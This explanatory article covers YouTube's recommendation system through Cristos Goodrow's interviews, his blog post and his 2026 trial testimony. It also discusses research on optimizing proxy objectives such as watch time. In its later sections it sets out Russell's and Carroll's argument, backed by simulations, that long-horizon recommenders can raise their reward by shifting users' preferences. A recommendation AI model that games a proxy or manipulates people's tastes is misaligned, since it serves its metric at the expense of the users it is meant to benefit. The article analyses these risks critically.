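# Cristos Goodrow on YouTube's recommendation algorithm and its effects on society

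## Who Cristos Goodrow is and how he describes YouTube's recommendation system

Cristos Goodrow is a vice president of engineering at YouTube, which Google owns. For years he led YouTube's work on search and discovery, which includes its recommendation system. This software chooses which videos to show each user on the homepage and in the "Up Next" panel that appears while a video plays. Outsiders cannot inspect it, and no one else at the company has publicly explained it in as much detail.

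Goodrow has described YouTube's recommendation system on three main occasions. In January 2020 he talked for an hour and a half with the computer scientist Lex Fridman on the *Cristos Goodrow* episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast. In September 2021 he wrote a long post, *On YouTube's Recommendation System*, for YouTube's official blog. In February 2026 he testified in Los Angeles in a trial over whether Google and Meta had set out to get young users hooked on their products, as Channels TV's *YouTube Exec Says Goal Was Viewer Value Not Addiction* (2026) reported.

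Goodrow is more candid in the podcast than in the other two sources. He told Fridman that he had worked at YouTube for seven years before he learned that the site had University of Southern California football games from the 1970s, and he wondered aloud what was broken. In the blog post, he uses old football highlights from the same university as an example of how well recommendations work.

Goodrow came to YouTube from Google Product Search in February 2011, as he recounts in *Stretch*, a chapter of the investor John Doerr's book on goal-setting, *Measure What Matters* (2018). YouTube then had about eight hundred employees, and a team of ten might set thirty or forty objectives for a quarter and finish fewer than half. At Product Search Goodrow had made teams cut their lists to three or four, and he did the same at YouTube once he took charge of search and discovery. By 2017 he was signing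 company announcements as vice president of engineering. One of them, *You know what's cool?* (Goodrow, 2017), celebrated YouTube viewing reaching a billion hours a day and presented that total as a measure of people's enjoyment. He still held the title in 2026, when *YouTube VP defends design at Calif. addiction trial; youth ad-revenue study probed* (Dinzeo, 2026) called him the executive who built the algorithm. That slightly overstates his role, because YouTube started work on recommendations in 2008, before he arrived, and in *Stretch* he credits Jim McFadden, an engineer in Google's research group, with being ahead of him on the "watch next" suggestions.

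The dispute over Goodrow's system is largely about measurement. YouTube says it wants people to get value from the videos they watch, but it cannot measure value directly. Engineers in that position choose a proxy objective, a measurable quantity that they build the system to increase instead. One candidate is the number of views. Goodrow said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that this falls short because people click on a video, see that it is poor and leave, so a video can collect many views without being any good. A system that increased views by promoting such videos would be an example of misaligned optimization, which means raising a proxy objective without serving the original goal, or while damaging it. People who worry about artificial intelligence often cite YouTube as a case of this at very large scale.

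### From popularity to a map of related videos

YouTube's early system ranked videos by popularity and put the top ones on a single "Trending" page. According to the YouTube post, few people watched them, and most viewing came from searches or links on other sites.

The first serious attempt at something better was collaborative filtering, which recommends videos that the same people tend to watch. As Goodrow described it on the Lex Fridman Podcast, YouTube records which videos the same person watches close together in time. Each video is a point in a graph, and the more people watch two videos close together, the nearer their points are. YouTube's engineers call this the related graph. A video's neighbours in the graph are natural suggestions for what to play next.

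This procedure doesn't use a video's subject, but it still groups sports videos with sports videos and music with music, because that is how people watch. Videos also group by language. Goodrow told Fridman about a researcher who wanted to study bilingual viewers because she assumed YouTube could not serve them well. When she looked for academic topics in English, the suggestions beside the video were all in English, and she concluded that YouTube had classified her as an English speaker. Then she searched for a video on making baklava, which she preferred to watch in Turkish, her first language, and every suggestion was in Turkish. Engineers had not written a rule for bilingual viewers. The suggestions changed language because the two groups of videos were in different parts of the graph.

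The method depends on honest behaviour, but Goodrow said that some people and machines try to profit by linking videos that do not belong together. It also has little data on a video until somebody has watched it alongside others. Since people usually find a new video by searching for it, he urged creators to write plain titles. He recalled an important *World of Warcraft* competition that nobody could find by typing the name of the game, because the title included only a match number and the two teams.

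Goodrow described users with an idea similar to the related graph for videos. He compared each user to a strand of DNA made up of every video that person has watched, or to a vector in the space of all videos. In the simplest version, the vector has one entry for each video on YouTube. The entry is 1 if the person has watched the video and 0 if not. Two people who have watched many of the same videos are close to each other in this space. If one of them has enjoyed a video the other hasn't seen, the system could recommend it to the other.

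To introduce people to a new subject, YouTube needs a suggestion that differs from what they usually watch and that they might still choose. A random pick from billions of videos would fail, since it would probably not even be in the viewer's language. So the engineers group videos into clusters with the help of an embedding, a technique that turns each video into a list of numbers so that similar videos get similar lists. They then measure how likely the people who watch one cluster are to watch another, quite different one. Goodrow's example was science and jazz. Suppose that P(jazz | science), the probability that a science viewer also watches jazz, turns out to be higher than P(backyard railroads | science). A science viewer will then see a jazz video once in a while. (The 2021 post keeps the jazz but swaps science for tennis.)

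Fridman asked how one video could suddenly reach almost everybody. His example was a video from the science channel Veritasium about 96 million black balls floating on a reservoir. It had drawn 38 million views and had appeared among the technical lectures he normally watched. Goodrow said the system shows a video to some people and, if they like it, shows it to more people who are a little like them. This circle of viewers keeps widening until the responses indicate that it has gone too far.

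YouTube changes almost nothing in its recommendation system without an A/B experiment, in which engineers show a change to some users but not others and compare the outcomes. By Goodrow's account, these experiments last from a week to several months and track hundreds of variables, each with a confidence interval, the range within which the true effect probably lies. Engineers would count it in a change's favour if viewers dismissed fewer videos or gave more five-star ratings in surveys. They also check how the change affects different channels.

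### Viewers as part of the algorithm

Goodrow does not much like the phrase "the YouTube algorithm". On the Lex Fridman Podcast, he said outsiders use it for a collection of code, machine learning systems and rules of thumb, combined with the behaviour of everyone who visits the site. He said the algorithm would stop working if nobody came to YouTube tomorrow. He concluded that when people complain about something the algorithm does, viewers may be the ones doing it, while the software mostly keeps track of them and reacts.

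He made a similar argument about sensational titles and thumbnails. Even if no algorithm ordered the videos, he said, people would still have to choose one from a lineup. He owns mathematics textbooks with identical yellow covers and popular science books with provocative ones, and he sees nothing wrong with an author wanting a compelling cover. However, for users who take offence at them, YouTube holds back videos with thumbnails that are too racy or titles that are too loud.

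This argument has considerable merit. The baklava story shows that recommendations can form patterns no designer specified, and a sudden rise in public interest in a subject could change what YouTube recommends without anyone changing the code. An outsider who sees only the list of suggestions will struggle to tell which part of it reflects the audience.

Viewers supply clicks, minutes, likes and complaints, but engineers decide how much each of these counts. When YouTube added watch time, the time people spend watching videos, to its signals in 2012, views immediately fell 20 percent, according to the YouTube post. Some of the rules are simpler, such as an early one that barred more than three videos in a row from the same channel. YouTube can also overrule signals from viewers out of a sense of responsibility, according to the post, as it does when it demotes misinformation that people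 enjoy.

Viewers' behaviour also depends on the software, because people pick from what is on the screen. Goodrow wrote in the same post that recommendations drive more viewing than searches or channel subscriptions do, so much of what YouTube records as its viewers' taste is their response to earlier recommendations.

Goodrow's description of A/B experiments further weakens his argument. An experiment gives comparable groups of viewers different software, so a clear difference between the groups comes from the software. When YouTube tests a particular change, it can therefore often answer the question that he presented as hard. But an experiment may miss slow or indirect effects. For instance, if a change leads creators to make different videos, those videos reach both groups, and the comparison will understate the effect.

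### What language models have changed since 2020

In the interview Goodrow called YouTube's ability to analyse the content of videos "somewhat crude". He said the software could recognise a sports video and probably tell that people were playing soccer, but probably not distinguish Manchester United from his daughter's team. Fridman asked how far YouTube had come, taking eight years earlier as zero, and Goodrow said it was maybe "less than a quarter of the way" to summarising a video well. He added that many of YouTube's systems rely almost entirely on audience behaviour at first and take the content into account as they improve.

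YouTube has since moved in that direction. *PLUM* (He, Heldt et al., 2025), which Goodrow co-authored, describes a recommender built on Gemini, Google's large language model, that was already in use for both long videos and Shorts, YouTube's short-form format. The older model gave every video an arbitrary identifier and learned a separate set of numbers for each one. The tables of these numbers were so large that the neural network made up only 0.4 percent of the model. PLUM gives each video a Semantic ID, a short sequence of codes computed from the video's text, images and sound. The first code has 2,048 possible values, the second 1,024, and so on, with each code adding detail missing from the earlier ones. The language model can then process a person's viewing history much as it processes a sentence, and predict the next video's codes as it would predict the next words.

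Semantic IDs still incorporate collaborative filtering, because training gives similar IDs to videos that people often watch together. When He and colleagues removed this step, the right video appeared among the model's top ten predictions in 12.6 percent of cases, down from 14.4 percent. Removing the combination of several content descriptions had a similar effect, lowering the figure to 12.8 percent. Gemini's general knowledge added little. A model that had first trained on YouTube's watch histories and video descriptions scored 0.28 on a similar test if it started from Gemini and 0.27 if it started from scratch. All of these tests concern which video a person watches next, so they aren't direct evidence about Goodrow's estimate for summarizing.

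PLUM selects candidate videos, which other models then rank. In live trials, He and colleagues added its candidates to the existing pool and compared the results with adding the same number from the best older model. Satisfaction was 0.06 percent higher with PLUM for long videos and 0.39 percent higher for Shorts. PLUM also spread 95 percent of its long-video recommendations across 2.6 times as many different videos as the older model did, and 95 percent of its Shorts recommendations across 13 times as many.

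YouTube also uses Semantic IDs at the ranking stage. The idea is older than PLUM, and He and colleagues cite earlier research in which such codes replaced arbitrary identifiers in ranking models. *Tokens are All You Need* (2026) reports a newer deployment in which the ranking model receives the codes of the video under consideration, the one now playing and those in the viewer's history. A measure the paper calls satisfied engagement rose by 0.80 percent on the page where people watch videos and by 0.09 percent across the site. These increases are small, but they represent a lot of viewing on a site this size. *IDs That Mean Something* (2026), a tutorial on the technique, mentions similar work at Meta and the Chinese video company Kuaishou, and reports that the codes help with new items that have no viewing history. *GenRec* (2026), a paper from Netflix, adds Spotify's podcast recommendations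 as another example.

None of this takes the choice of goal away from the designers. In simplified form, PLUM's final stage of training minimises

loss = −Σ r(user, video) × log P(next code | context, history, codes so far)

The sum runs over the codes of a video that a viewer clicked. The logarithm reflects how well the model predicted each code. Engineers write r, which He and colleagues call a "handcrafted reward signal" for the click. The higher the reward, the more the model learns from that click. To save computing time, YouTube uses the reward to decide which clicks enter the training data and then weights those clicks equally.

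Whether PLUM looks better than the old model also depends on the measure. With long videos, people clicked on PLUM's suggestions 42 percent more often and watched a 32 percent larger fraction of each video, but they spent 28 percent less time per view, which suggests that the videos were shorter. Multiplying the ratios for clicks and time gives 1.42 × 0.72, or about 1.02, so each suggestion shown led to roughly as much viewing time as before.

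## Watch time as a goal, from the 2012 change to the 2026 trial

The goals of increasing clicks and increasing viewing time conflicted at YouTube long before PLUM, and at first the company built its recommendations to increase clicks. Soon after giving up that approach, YouTube conceded in *YouTube Now*, a post for video creators, that it had ended up rewarding thumbnails that showed cleavage.

In his 2021 YouTube post, Goodrow gives the example of a tennis fan ten years earlier who searches for highlights of that year's Wimbledon match. The fan clicks on a video whose title and thumbnail promise footage, but it shows a person in a bedroom talking about the match. The next suggestion is another fan talking, and the footage appears only after several more clicks. Each click adds a view, so a search that takes five videos to reach the match produces more views than one that reaches it at once,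 even though it serves the fan worse.

Viewing time can distinguish between videos with the same number of views. If a fan watches 20 minutes of highlights and a few seconds of commentary, Goodrow wrote, YouTube can safely assume the highlights were more valuable. He was more cautious on the Lex Fridman Podcast, where he said that the time people spend on a video is related, though perhaps not perfectly, to the value they get from it.

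Companies also count views differently. Facebook counted a view whenever a user saw a video for at least three seconds, according to Business Insider's *The 'terrifying' moment in 2012 when YouTube changed its entire philosophy*, and Goodrow seemed frustrated that the press was comparing YouTube and Facebook by views. He said YouTube was no longer trying to maximize them.

### The argument inside the company

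In September 2011, seven months after he joined YouTube, Goodrow sent his boss and the company's leaders an email with the subject line "Watch time, and only watch time". He proposed that, all other things being equal, YouTube should aim to increase the time people spent watching. As he recounts in *Stretch*, many people at Google thought this was heresy, because Google Search tried to send people to another site as quickly as possible, while he wanted to keep them on YouTube. The change would also reduce views, the number users and creators cared about most. It would cost money at first, because YouTube showed ads only before a video started, so fewer starts meant fewer ads.

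Goodrow made his case with a hypothetical user who types "How do I tie a bow tie?" One video teaches the knot precisely in a minute. Another is ten minutes long, full of jokes, and may or may not teach the viewer to tie a bow tie. His colleagues from Google Search would put the short video first because the user has an event to get to, but Goodrow would put the long one first. He said people who wanted only the knot could still pick the short video, but YouTube's job was to keep people "engaged and hanging out with us". He added that viewers are happier "by definition" watching seven minutes of a ten-minute video, or even two minutes of it, than all of a one-minute video.

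Watch time is much harder to defend in the bow tie example than in the tennis one. The tennis fan wants footage and stays with the video that has it, so ranking by time helps. The person with the bow tie has also said what they want, but ranking by time puts the better answer second. Goodrow could defend that ranking as a judgment about what most YouTube visitors enjoy, but "by definition" leaves no room for the judgment to be wrong. It implies that two minutes of a video that somebody gives up on must be worth more than one minute that solved the problem. By the time he spoke to Fridman in 2020, he was making the weaker claim that time and value are related.

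Goodrow won the argument after six months, and on 15 March 2012 YouTube launched a recommendation algorithm that optimized for watch time. The change immediately cut views by 20 percent. Goodrow wrote in 2021 that YouTube accepted the drop because it believed delivering more value to viewers was more important. YouTube reported in *YouTube Now* that viewing time across the site rose immediately and kept rising as engineers made further adjustments. If views fell by 20 percent and total viewing time did not fall, the average view must have become at least 25 percent longer.

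These figures fit the Wimbledon story, in which people waste fewer clicks and spend more time on what they came for. They fit the bow-tie story equally well, because putting long, entertaining videos ahead of short, useful ones would also produce fewer views and more minutes. To tell the two apart, YouTube would have to ask viewers what they thought of the videos, which it began to do later.

YouTube also told creators that it now favoured suggestions that would increase a person's viewing time "not only on the next view, but also successive views thereafter". Some creators had been shortening their videos so that more people would reach the end, and others had been lengthening them to collect more minutes. YouTube warned both groups that the tactic might not work, because it judged videos by how much they contributed to a longer session on the site. It said it had "a lot of growing to do",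 since the average household still watched several hours of television a day.

### A billion hours a day

In November 2012 Shishir Mehrotra, who ran YouTube's technical side day-to-day, took a few colleagues, including Goodrow, aside at the company's annual leadership summit in Los Angeles. He was about to announce a goal of one billion hours of viewing a day and asked when they could reach it. They thought 2015 was too soon and that 2017 "sounded weird", so just before Mehrotra went on stage they settled on the end of 2016. To make the number less daunting, Mehrotra pointed out that it was under 20 percent of the time the world spent watching television.

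*Stretch* describes the goal as a tenfold increase, which looks too high. *Testimony of Rachel Lanier* (Lanier, 2026), a statement to a US Senate subcommittee by a lawyer who had sued YouTube, reproduces slides from a March 2013 company meeting that put viewing at 175 million hours a day. The goal of a billion hours a day is 5.7 times that. According to the same slides, YouTube needed to grow by 45 to 56 percent a year. Four years at 56 percent would bring viewing to slightly more than a billion hours a day, whereas a tenfold rise in four years takes growth of about 78 percent a year. Even compared with the lower total in *YouTube Now*, just over 4 billion hours a month, the goal is only about seven and a half times as high.

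Susan Wojcicki, who became YouTube's chief executive in February 2014 and tells part of the story in *Stretch*, broke the goal into two factors:

daily watch time = daily viewers × average viewing time per viewer

She thought YouTube was already doing well on how long each viewer watched. The company's research suggested that it had much more room to grow by finding new viewers than by getting teenage boys to watch twice as much. A billion hours a day could come from many people watching moderately, so the total doesn't show that anyone watched too much. But YouTube worked on both. One slide that Lanier reproduced set out priorities for raising the number of daily viewers and the watch time per visit. The features included autoplay, which starts the next video without a click. The objective printed in *Stretch* also lists growth in "kids' engagement" among the ways to reach a billion hours.

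From 2013 to 2016 the goal was first on YouTube's annual list of objectives. Goodrow's name appeared beside it at every weekly staff meeting, and he had told Mehrotra that he would resign from Google if they missed the deadline. Soon after Wojcicki arrived, he brought her a 46-slide presentation, and by the fifth slide he had told her that YouTube was far behind. Wojcicki backed the goal, but she called it "a religion at YouTube, to the exclusion of nearly all else" and worried that something so black-and-white could do harm if nobody managed it properly.

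Goodrow says he and his colleagues were not absolutists about watch time and sometimes accepted less of it for the sake of viewers. His example is a decision to stop recommending tabloid-style videos such as "World's Worst Parents", whose thumbnail showed a baby in a pot on a stove. After three weeks the policy had reduced watch time by half a percent, but YouTube kept it. After three months watch time in the group under the policy was higher than before. In the YouTube post, Goodrow dated the demotion to 2015 and put the gain at 0.5 percent over two and a half months.

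YouTube deserves credit for sticking with its decision while watch time was down. But the drop was temporary, so the episode doesn't show what the company would have done about a protective measure that lowered watch time permanently. It does show that a short A/B experiment can mislead, since one that ended after three weeks would have given the wrong answer here, even for someone who cared only about watch time.

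Goodrow writes in *Stretch* that once the goal was in place, YouTube never did anything without measuring the effect on watch time. If a change might slow progress toward the goal, his team estimated by how much and built a consensus before going ahead. Proposals to protect viewers therefore needed extra justification if they would reduce watch time.

YouTube was barely on schedule at the start of 2016, and growth lagged over the summer while people were outdoors. Engineers looked for improvements as small as 0.2 percent and found about 150 small gains that year. If each had added only 0.2 percent, together they would have raised watch time by about 35 percent. Viewers came back in September, and one Monday that autumn Goodrow saw on his graph that YouTube had passed a billion hours a day over the weekend, ahead of the deadline. Daily views, which had dropped in 2012, also rose sharply over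 those four years.

### Goodrow on the witness stand

The watch time goal became a problem for Goodrow in February 2026, at the trial of K.G.M. v. Meta and YouTube in Los Angeles. It was the first of thousands of similar cases to reach a jury. The plaintiff, whom the lawyers called Kaley, was 20. She had started using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine, and she said the two platforms had contributed to her anxiety, depression and thoughts of suicide. Her lawyers argued that both were defective products. TikTok and Snapchat had settled with her before the trial.

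Her lead lawyer, Mark Lanier, questioned Goodrow on 23 February. Channels TV reported that Lanier pressed him on the billion-hour goal and told jurors that Goodrow profited personally from keeping people watching, because his pay rose with the company's share price. Lanier had Goodrow describe how YouTube added recommendations, autoplay and a version for children, and said that such features drew users onto a "treadmill of continuous checking". He also showed Goodrow company documents that made viewer engagement a priority.

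Goodrow replied that "YouTube is not designed to maximize time". He said its purpose was to give people the most value, and that "we don't want anybody to be addicted to anything". He also defended the billion-hour goal as a measure of value to users, according to *YouTube executive pressed about 1-billion-hour watch time goal at Calif. trial* (Dinzeo, 2026). When Mark Lanier cited research on the harm of watching too much, Goodrow agreed that children should not lose sleep because of YouTube and said this was why it had viewing timers and break reminders.

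He also said he had let his own children watch for five or six hours a day and that it had been "very good" for them, as Clough (2026), in *YouTube VP Says 5-6 Hours Daily 'Very Good' For His Kids*, reported. The remark makes an easy target, but it contains his best argument, which is that the number of hours says little until one knows what fills them. He had told Fridman that his younger daughter, a ballet dancer, learned routines by pausing and replaying videos of professionals, and that a mathematics channel got his son through linear algebra. (He had also told Fridman that he would not recommend spending all of one's waking hours on YouTube.)

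Goodrow told the jury that people want to find something to watch as quickly as possible and get frustrated if they have to scroll. A lot of scrolling, he said, means that the recommendation system has failed. On the next day of testimony, he again said that the system did not encourage endless scrolling, Dinzeo reported.

This is probably true for ordinary videos, but it does little to answer the charge. YouTube's goal counted hours of watching, not time spent scrolling past thumbnails. Engineers trying to maximize watch time would also want to minimize scrolling, and autoplay removes the need to scroll. The break reminders are better evidence for Goodrow, because a company that cared only about watch time would have no reason to interrupt viewing. The strength of that evidence depends on how many children see a reminder and then stop watching.

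Goodrow's denial that YouTube maximizes watch time is hard to reconcile with the company's 2012 statement to creators that it was optimizing for longer sessions. However, he was speaking in the present tense, and by 2026 YouTube had been using measures of satisfaction for years. He was also talking about what the company wants, while the 2012 post described what it had built the system to increase. A company can sincerely want to provide value and still run software that increases watch time, as is usual with a proxy objective, so his sincerity doesn't settle whether the proxy worked.

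The argument about his pay has a similar gap, since a rising share price would reward Goodrow for satisfied viewers as much as for compulsive ones. Fortune (2019) reported that YouTube used its corporate metrics to decide how to pay staff and how to build software such as the recommendation system. Unlike a rising share price, pay based on those metrics rewards staff directly for raising them.

### What the jury heard about intent and harm

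Some of the trial exhibits described aims beyond the billion-hour goal. Rachel Lanier, who tried the case with her father Mark, described several to the Senate subcommittee. In a June 2012 email chain, someone at YouTube described the aim as "not viewership, it's viewer addiction". In a February 2016 presentation, the team responsible for the main YouTube app listed "Addictive" among the qualities it hoped the app would have, and called for an experience that would "compel users to come back more and more often".

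These documents are the strongest evidence for her side because they come from inside the company and contain the word that Goodrow rejected. But they don't establish her claim that YouTube chose watch time as a means to addiction. The email chain was about a review of an app for creators, the 2016 presentation came from a single team, and technology companies often use "addictive" as loose praise. The billion-hour slides set a growth target. A 2015 presentation that compared Google's products to slot machines was a warning from Tristan Harris, then the company's design ethicist. It shows that Google had heard the criticism, which matters for negligence, but it was not a plan to addict anyone.

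Google's lawyer, Luis Li, focused on Kaley herself. *Google tells jurors plaintiff not addicted to YouTube in bellwether trial* (Daily Journal, 2026) reports his figures, which showed that she watched YouTube for an average of 29 minutes a day over five years. She averaged 4 minutes and 9 seconds on autoplay and 1 minute and 14 seconds on Shorts. About 10,000 pages of medical records mentioned YouTube once, in a note that she used a video to help her sleep when she felt anxious. Li added that Kaley's lawyers had made no claims against YouTube in their early filings.

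If those numbers are representative, it is hard to see how the amount of viewing alone could have done her serious harm, but they may not be representative. Bloomberg Law's *YouTube Lawyer Sees No Addiction From Half Hour of Videos* (2026) describes the 29 minutes as an average over the last five years. Kaley was 20, so the average starts when she was about 15 and leaves out most of the childhood in which she said the trouble started. An average can also hide long sessions on bad days.

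The plaintiff's own account also changed. Li told jurors that in pretrial testimony the year before, she had said that she did not consider herself an addict and that neither her father nor her therapist thought she was one. On the stand, she said that addiction to Instagram and YouTube had led to her depression and body image problems, according to ABA Journal's *Plaintiff testifies about addiction in trial against social media companies* (2026). Meta's lawyer blamed a troubled home and said her difficulties began before she used social media.

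On 25 March 2026 the jury found both companies negligent. It awarded Kaley $3 million in compensatory damages and assigned 30 percent of the fault to YouTube and the rest to Meta. It added punitive damages of $900,000 against YouTube and $2.1 million against Meta. YouTube's share of the total is therefore $1.8 million, a trivial sum for Google, but thousands of other plaintiffs have similar claims pending.

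The jurors rejected Google's position that YouTube bore no responsibility for what happened to Kaley. But they were judging one person's history and several design features together, so their verdict did not isolate the effect of the recommendation system or the watch-time goal, and it could not show how either affects the typical viewer. The court denied the companies' post-trial motions in June, and YouTube appealed in July.

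## Satisfaction surveys and the problem of optimizing for the wrong thing

Six years before the trial, Goodrow explained his own objection to watch time on the Lex Fridman Podcast. Late one night he had been clicking through television channels and ended up watching *Under Siege 2*, for reasons he couldn't explain. Measured by watch time, the evening was a success, but he said that if someone had asked him the next day whether he was glad he had watched it, he would have wished he had gone to bed, read a book or done almost anything else.

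In the 2021 YouTube post, he told a slightly different story, in which he stays up late watching random videos when he could have used YouTube to learn a language or improve his cooking. A survey can help with that regret, because the system can learn to suggest a cooking tutorial next time. It helps less with the television story, in which going to bed was the better choice, because a recommendation system can only rank videos.

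### How YouTube calculates valued watch time

YouTube asks some viewers to rate a video they have watched on a scale of one to five stars. Goodrow told Fridman that the question comes the next day. If the rating is very low or very high, the survey also asks why, for instance whether the video was inspirational or meaningful. YouTube counts the time a person spent on the video as valued watch time only if they gave it four or five stars.

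Most people never fill out a survey, so engineers trained a model on the answers they had to predict how everyone else would have rated what they watched. They check its predictions against answers kept out of the training data. The recommendation system uses these predictions together with clicks and watch time. According to Fortune, a spokeswoman said YouTube had changed the system in 2016 to "focus on satisfaction".

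Other signals supplement the surveys, but people use YouTube's buttons in different ways. Some viewers told YouTube that they never subscribed to channels because they couldn't afford it, although subscribing is free. Others subscribed to channels they didn't intend to watch, as a kind of high five. Goodrow said that likes predict satisfaction imperfectly, and that the system gives little weight to shares from people who share everything, including videos they rate one or two stars. The system also considers dismissals, when a viewer tells YouTube not to show a video again.

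When Fridman asked what success looked like for a viewer, Goodrow said the simplest sign was the person coming back another day, because people don't return to things they find no value in. But habit also brings people back, and one exhibit at the Los Angeles trial contained a call for an app that would "compel" users to return. Ratings are better evidence of value. Ideally, Goodrow said, every survey would come back with five stars and people would call each video the best they had ever seen on YouTube, though he found it hard to imagine getting there.

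### An example with three videos

Suppose YouTube has to choose between three videos. The numbers here are invented, and the calculation is not YouTube's formula. Expected watch time is the chance of a click multiplied by the minutes a person watches after clicking. Expected valued watch time is expected watch time multiplied by the chance of a four- or five-star rating.

| Video | Chance of a click | Minutes watched | Chance of a high rating | Expected watch time | Expected valued watch time |
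|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | 0.5 | 20% | 0.1 | 0.02 |
| B | 0.08 | 10 | 80% | 0.8 | 0.64 |
| C | 0.10 | 40 | 15% | 4.0 | 0.60 |

Video A gets the most clicks, but people abandon it after half a minute. C has by far the most watch time but, like Goodrow's late-night film, leaves few viewers glad they watched. B, which most of its viewers would rate highly, has the most valued watch time.

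B wins only narrowly, because valued watch time still counts minutes. If people watched C for 43 minutes instead of 40, C would rank first, even though 85 percent of its viewers would not rate it highly. The same problem affects the bow-tie videos from Goodrow's 2011 argument. Suppose viewers are equally likely to click either video, and every viewer gives the one-minute lesson five stars. A comic video that people watch for seven minutes would still rank above the lesson, even if only 15 percent of its viewers rated it highly.

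Engineers could leave out the minutes and multiply the chance of a click by the chance of a high rating. B would then score 0.064, A 0.04 and C 0.015. But this measure would have its own bias, because a good one-minute clip would count as much as a good documentary.

### Two criticisms and two replies

Guillaume Chaslot, a former YouTube engineer who worked on recommendations, argues that a system designed to increase watch time will promote whatever keeps people watching, whether or not it is true or good for them.

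Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, claims in his book *Human Compatible* (2019) that software rewarded for clicks can increase its reward either by finding what a person likes or by showing things that gradually change the person into someone whose clicks are easier to predict. This can happen without anyone intending it and without the software understanding people, because training reinforces whatever has raised the reward.

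Russell later co-wrote a technical version of the argument with Carroll, Dragan and others, *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022). They point out that some tastes are easier to satisfy than others, perhaps because there is more material for them or because people with strong tastes engage more than people with mild ones. A system that maximizes long-term engagement therefore has an incentive to move people towards those tastes.

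Surveys are a good but incomplete solution to the problem Chaslot raises. In the example, using them moves C from first place by a wide margin to second. They don't resolve Russell's concern, because software rewarded for high ratings could also raise its score by making people easier to please.

The usual reply to Russell is that a recommender only predicts a person's next response. If training doesn't reward it for what the person does later, it is unlikely to learn to make recommendations that do worse now but change the person's tastes. Whether this defence works for YouTube depends on how far into the future its software takes viewers' behaviour into account.

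### How far ahead YouTube's software looks

By 2018 YouTube was already using a recommender that looked beyond the next response. Chen, Beutel and colleagues (2018), in *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System*, describe one that YouTube trained by reinforcement learning, in which software learns from rewards for its actions. The credit for a recommendation is

R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

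Here r₀ is the reward for the recommended video, and r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards for what follows. The discount γ, which lies between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Suppose the reward is minutes watched and γ is 0.9. A five-minute video that leads to two ten-minute ones earns 5 + 9 + 8.1, or 22.1. A twelve-minute video earns 12 if the person then leaves. Software that maximized only r₀ would choose the twelve-minute video.

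Chen and colleagues added up rewards over 4 to 10 hours, so a video could get credit for starting a long evening of viewing but not for changing a viewer's taste over months. The software was only one of many programs that proposed videos, and a separate model ranked the proposals.

Their training method also limited the software's ability to plan. The software learned from records of what older recommenders had shown, so Chen and colleagues gave extra weight to videos that the new version would choose more often than the older recommenders had. But to keep the estimates stable, they made this correction only for the current recommendation, so the credit for later viewing still reflected what the older systems had shown next. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026) extends their correction over several recommendations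 in a row, which should make longer plans easier to learn.

The 2018 paper's goal is each user's "long term satisfaction", but the signs of satisfaction it mentions are clicks and watch time. In one live experiment, viewing time did not change significantly and people watched 0.53 percent more videos, which Chen and colleagues took as a sign of greater enjoyment. In the next experiment, viewing time rose by 0.85 percent and the number of videos fell by 0.16 percent, which they also treated as an improvement. Either reading may be right, but neither result includes viewer ratings, even though the paper came out two years after YouTube said it had changed its focus to satisfaction.

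*Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems* (Ie, Jain and colleagues, 2019) calls YouTube's existing ranking model "myopic" because it scored videos by the immediate engagement it predicted. This supports the reply to Russell, at least for the model that made the final choice in 2019. But in a second experiment, which lasted three weeks, Ie and colleagues gave a small share of homepage visitors a version that also counted engagement on later visits, up to a limit of several days. Those visitors' sessions had significantly more engagement time.

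So some of YouTube's recommendation software does more than predict the next response. Still, these papers give Russell's argument only modest support, because the system in regular use looked hours ahead and the more ambitious one was a trial. PLUM, which learns from individual clicks, is closer to software that only predicts the next response.

YouTube's engineers run A/B experiments that can last for months, so they can end up selecting changes for their effects over a longer period than the software itself optimizes for. If a change altered people's tastes in a way that made them watch more or give higher ratings, it could win such an experiment without anyone knowing why.

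Looking ahead can also be good for viewers. Software that only predicts the next response can't learn that a film will leave Goodrow annoyed tomorrow. In one of Ie and colleagues' simulations, the best long-term method produced 4.8 percent more engagement than random recommendations, compared with 2.3 percent for the short-sighted method. The average quality of what people saw was also higher. On its help pages, YouTube now lists "maximize long-term viewer satisfaction" as one of its two goals. To pursue that goal directly, YouTube would need software that gives recommendations credit for their later effects, and giving that credit also creates the incentive Russell describes.

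Researchers at Google have tried to combine the two approaches. *Reward Shaping for User Satisfaction* (Christakopoulou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes one network that predicts how satisfied people are with everything they have consumed and another that chooses recommendations and is trained on a reward that includes the predicted satisfaction. The paper reports promising live experiments on a large platform, which it doesn't name. Two of the co-authors, Minmin Chen and Ed Chi, had worked on YouTube's 2018 system. A better reward makes the approach more useful to viewers, but the system could still earn that reward by changing the viewers themselves.

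### A simulation of changing tastes

Carroll and colleagues simulated what this incentive might do, representing each person's taste as a direction on a circle. Everyone's taste started near 130 degrees. People whose tastes were near 80 or 270 degrees chose less randomly, so a recommender could get more engagement from them. One recommender maximized immediate engagement, and another used reinforcement learning to maximize total engagement over time.

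The long-term recommender got more engagement than the short-sighted one, 7.49 against 5.71. But when Carroll and colleagues scored the same choices by the tastes people had at the start, the long-term recommender got −0.08 and the short-sighted one 1.99. The long-term recommender had shifted people away from their original tastes and made their tastes more alike. The short-sighted one did the same to a lesser degree, so considering only the next response did not fully prevent the shift.

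When the researchers penalized such changes, the long-term recommender scored 6.21 when judged by people's original tastes, while engagement fell by about 30 percent, to 5.28. The researchers call this loss slight, but a company that had spent a year looking for gains of 0.2 percent would probably disagree.

Carroll and colleagues used simulated people and chose a setting in which manipulation would be rewarded. They acknowledge that not every real setting is like that, and that nobody had yet measured how much harmful influence on preferences occurs in practice. Their results show that Russell's mechanism can work, which is a reason to look for it on YouTube, but they don't show that it occurs there.

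### What people watch and what they say they want

The best evidence on real users comes from Twitter. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), Milli, Carroll and colleagues audited Twitter's ranking algorithm, testing it from outside by recording what it returned. In February 2023 they collected the first ten tweets it would have shown each of 806 users, and the ten latest tweets from accounts those users followed. The users then said whether they wanted to see more tweets like these, without knowing which list each tweet came from.

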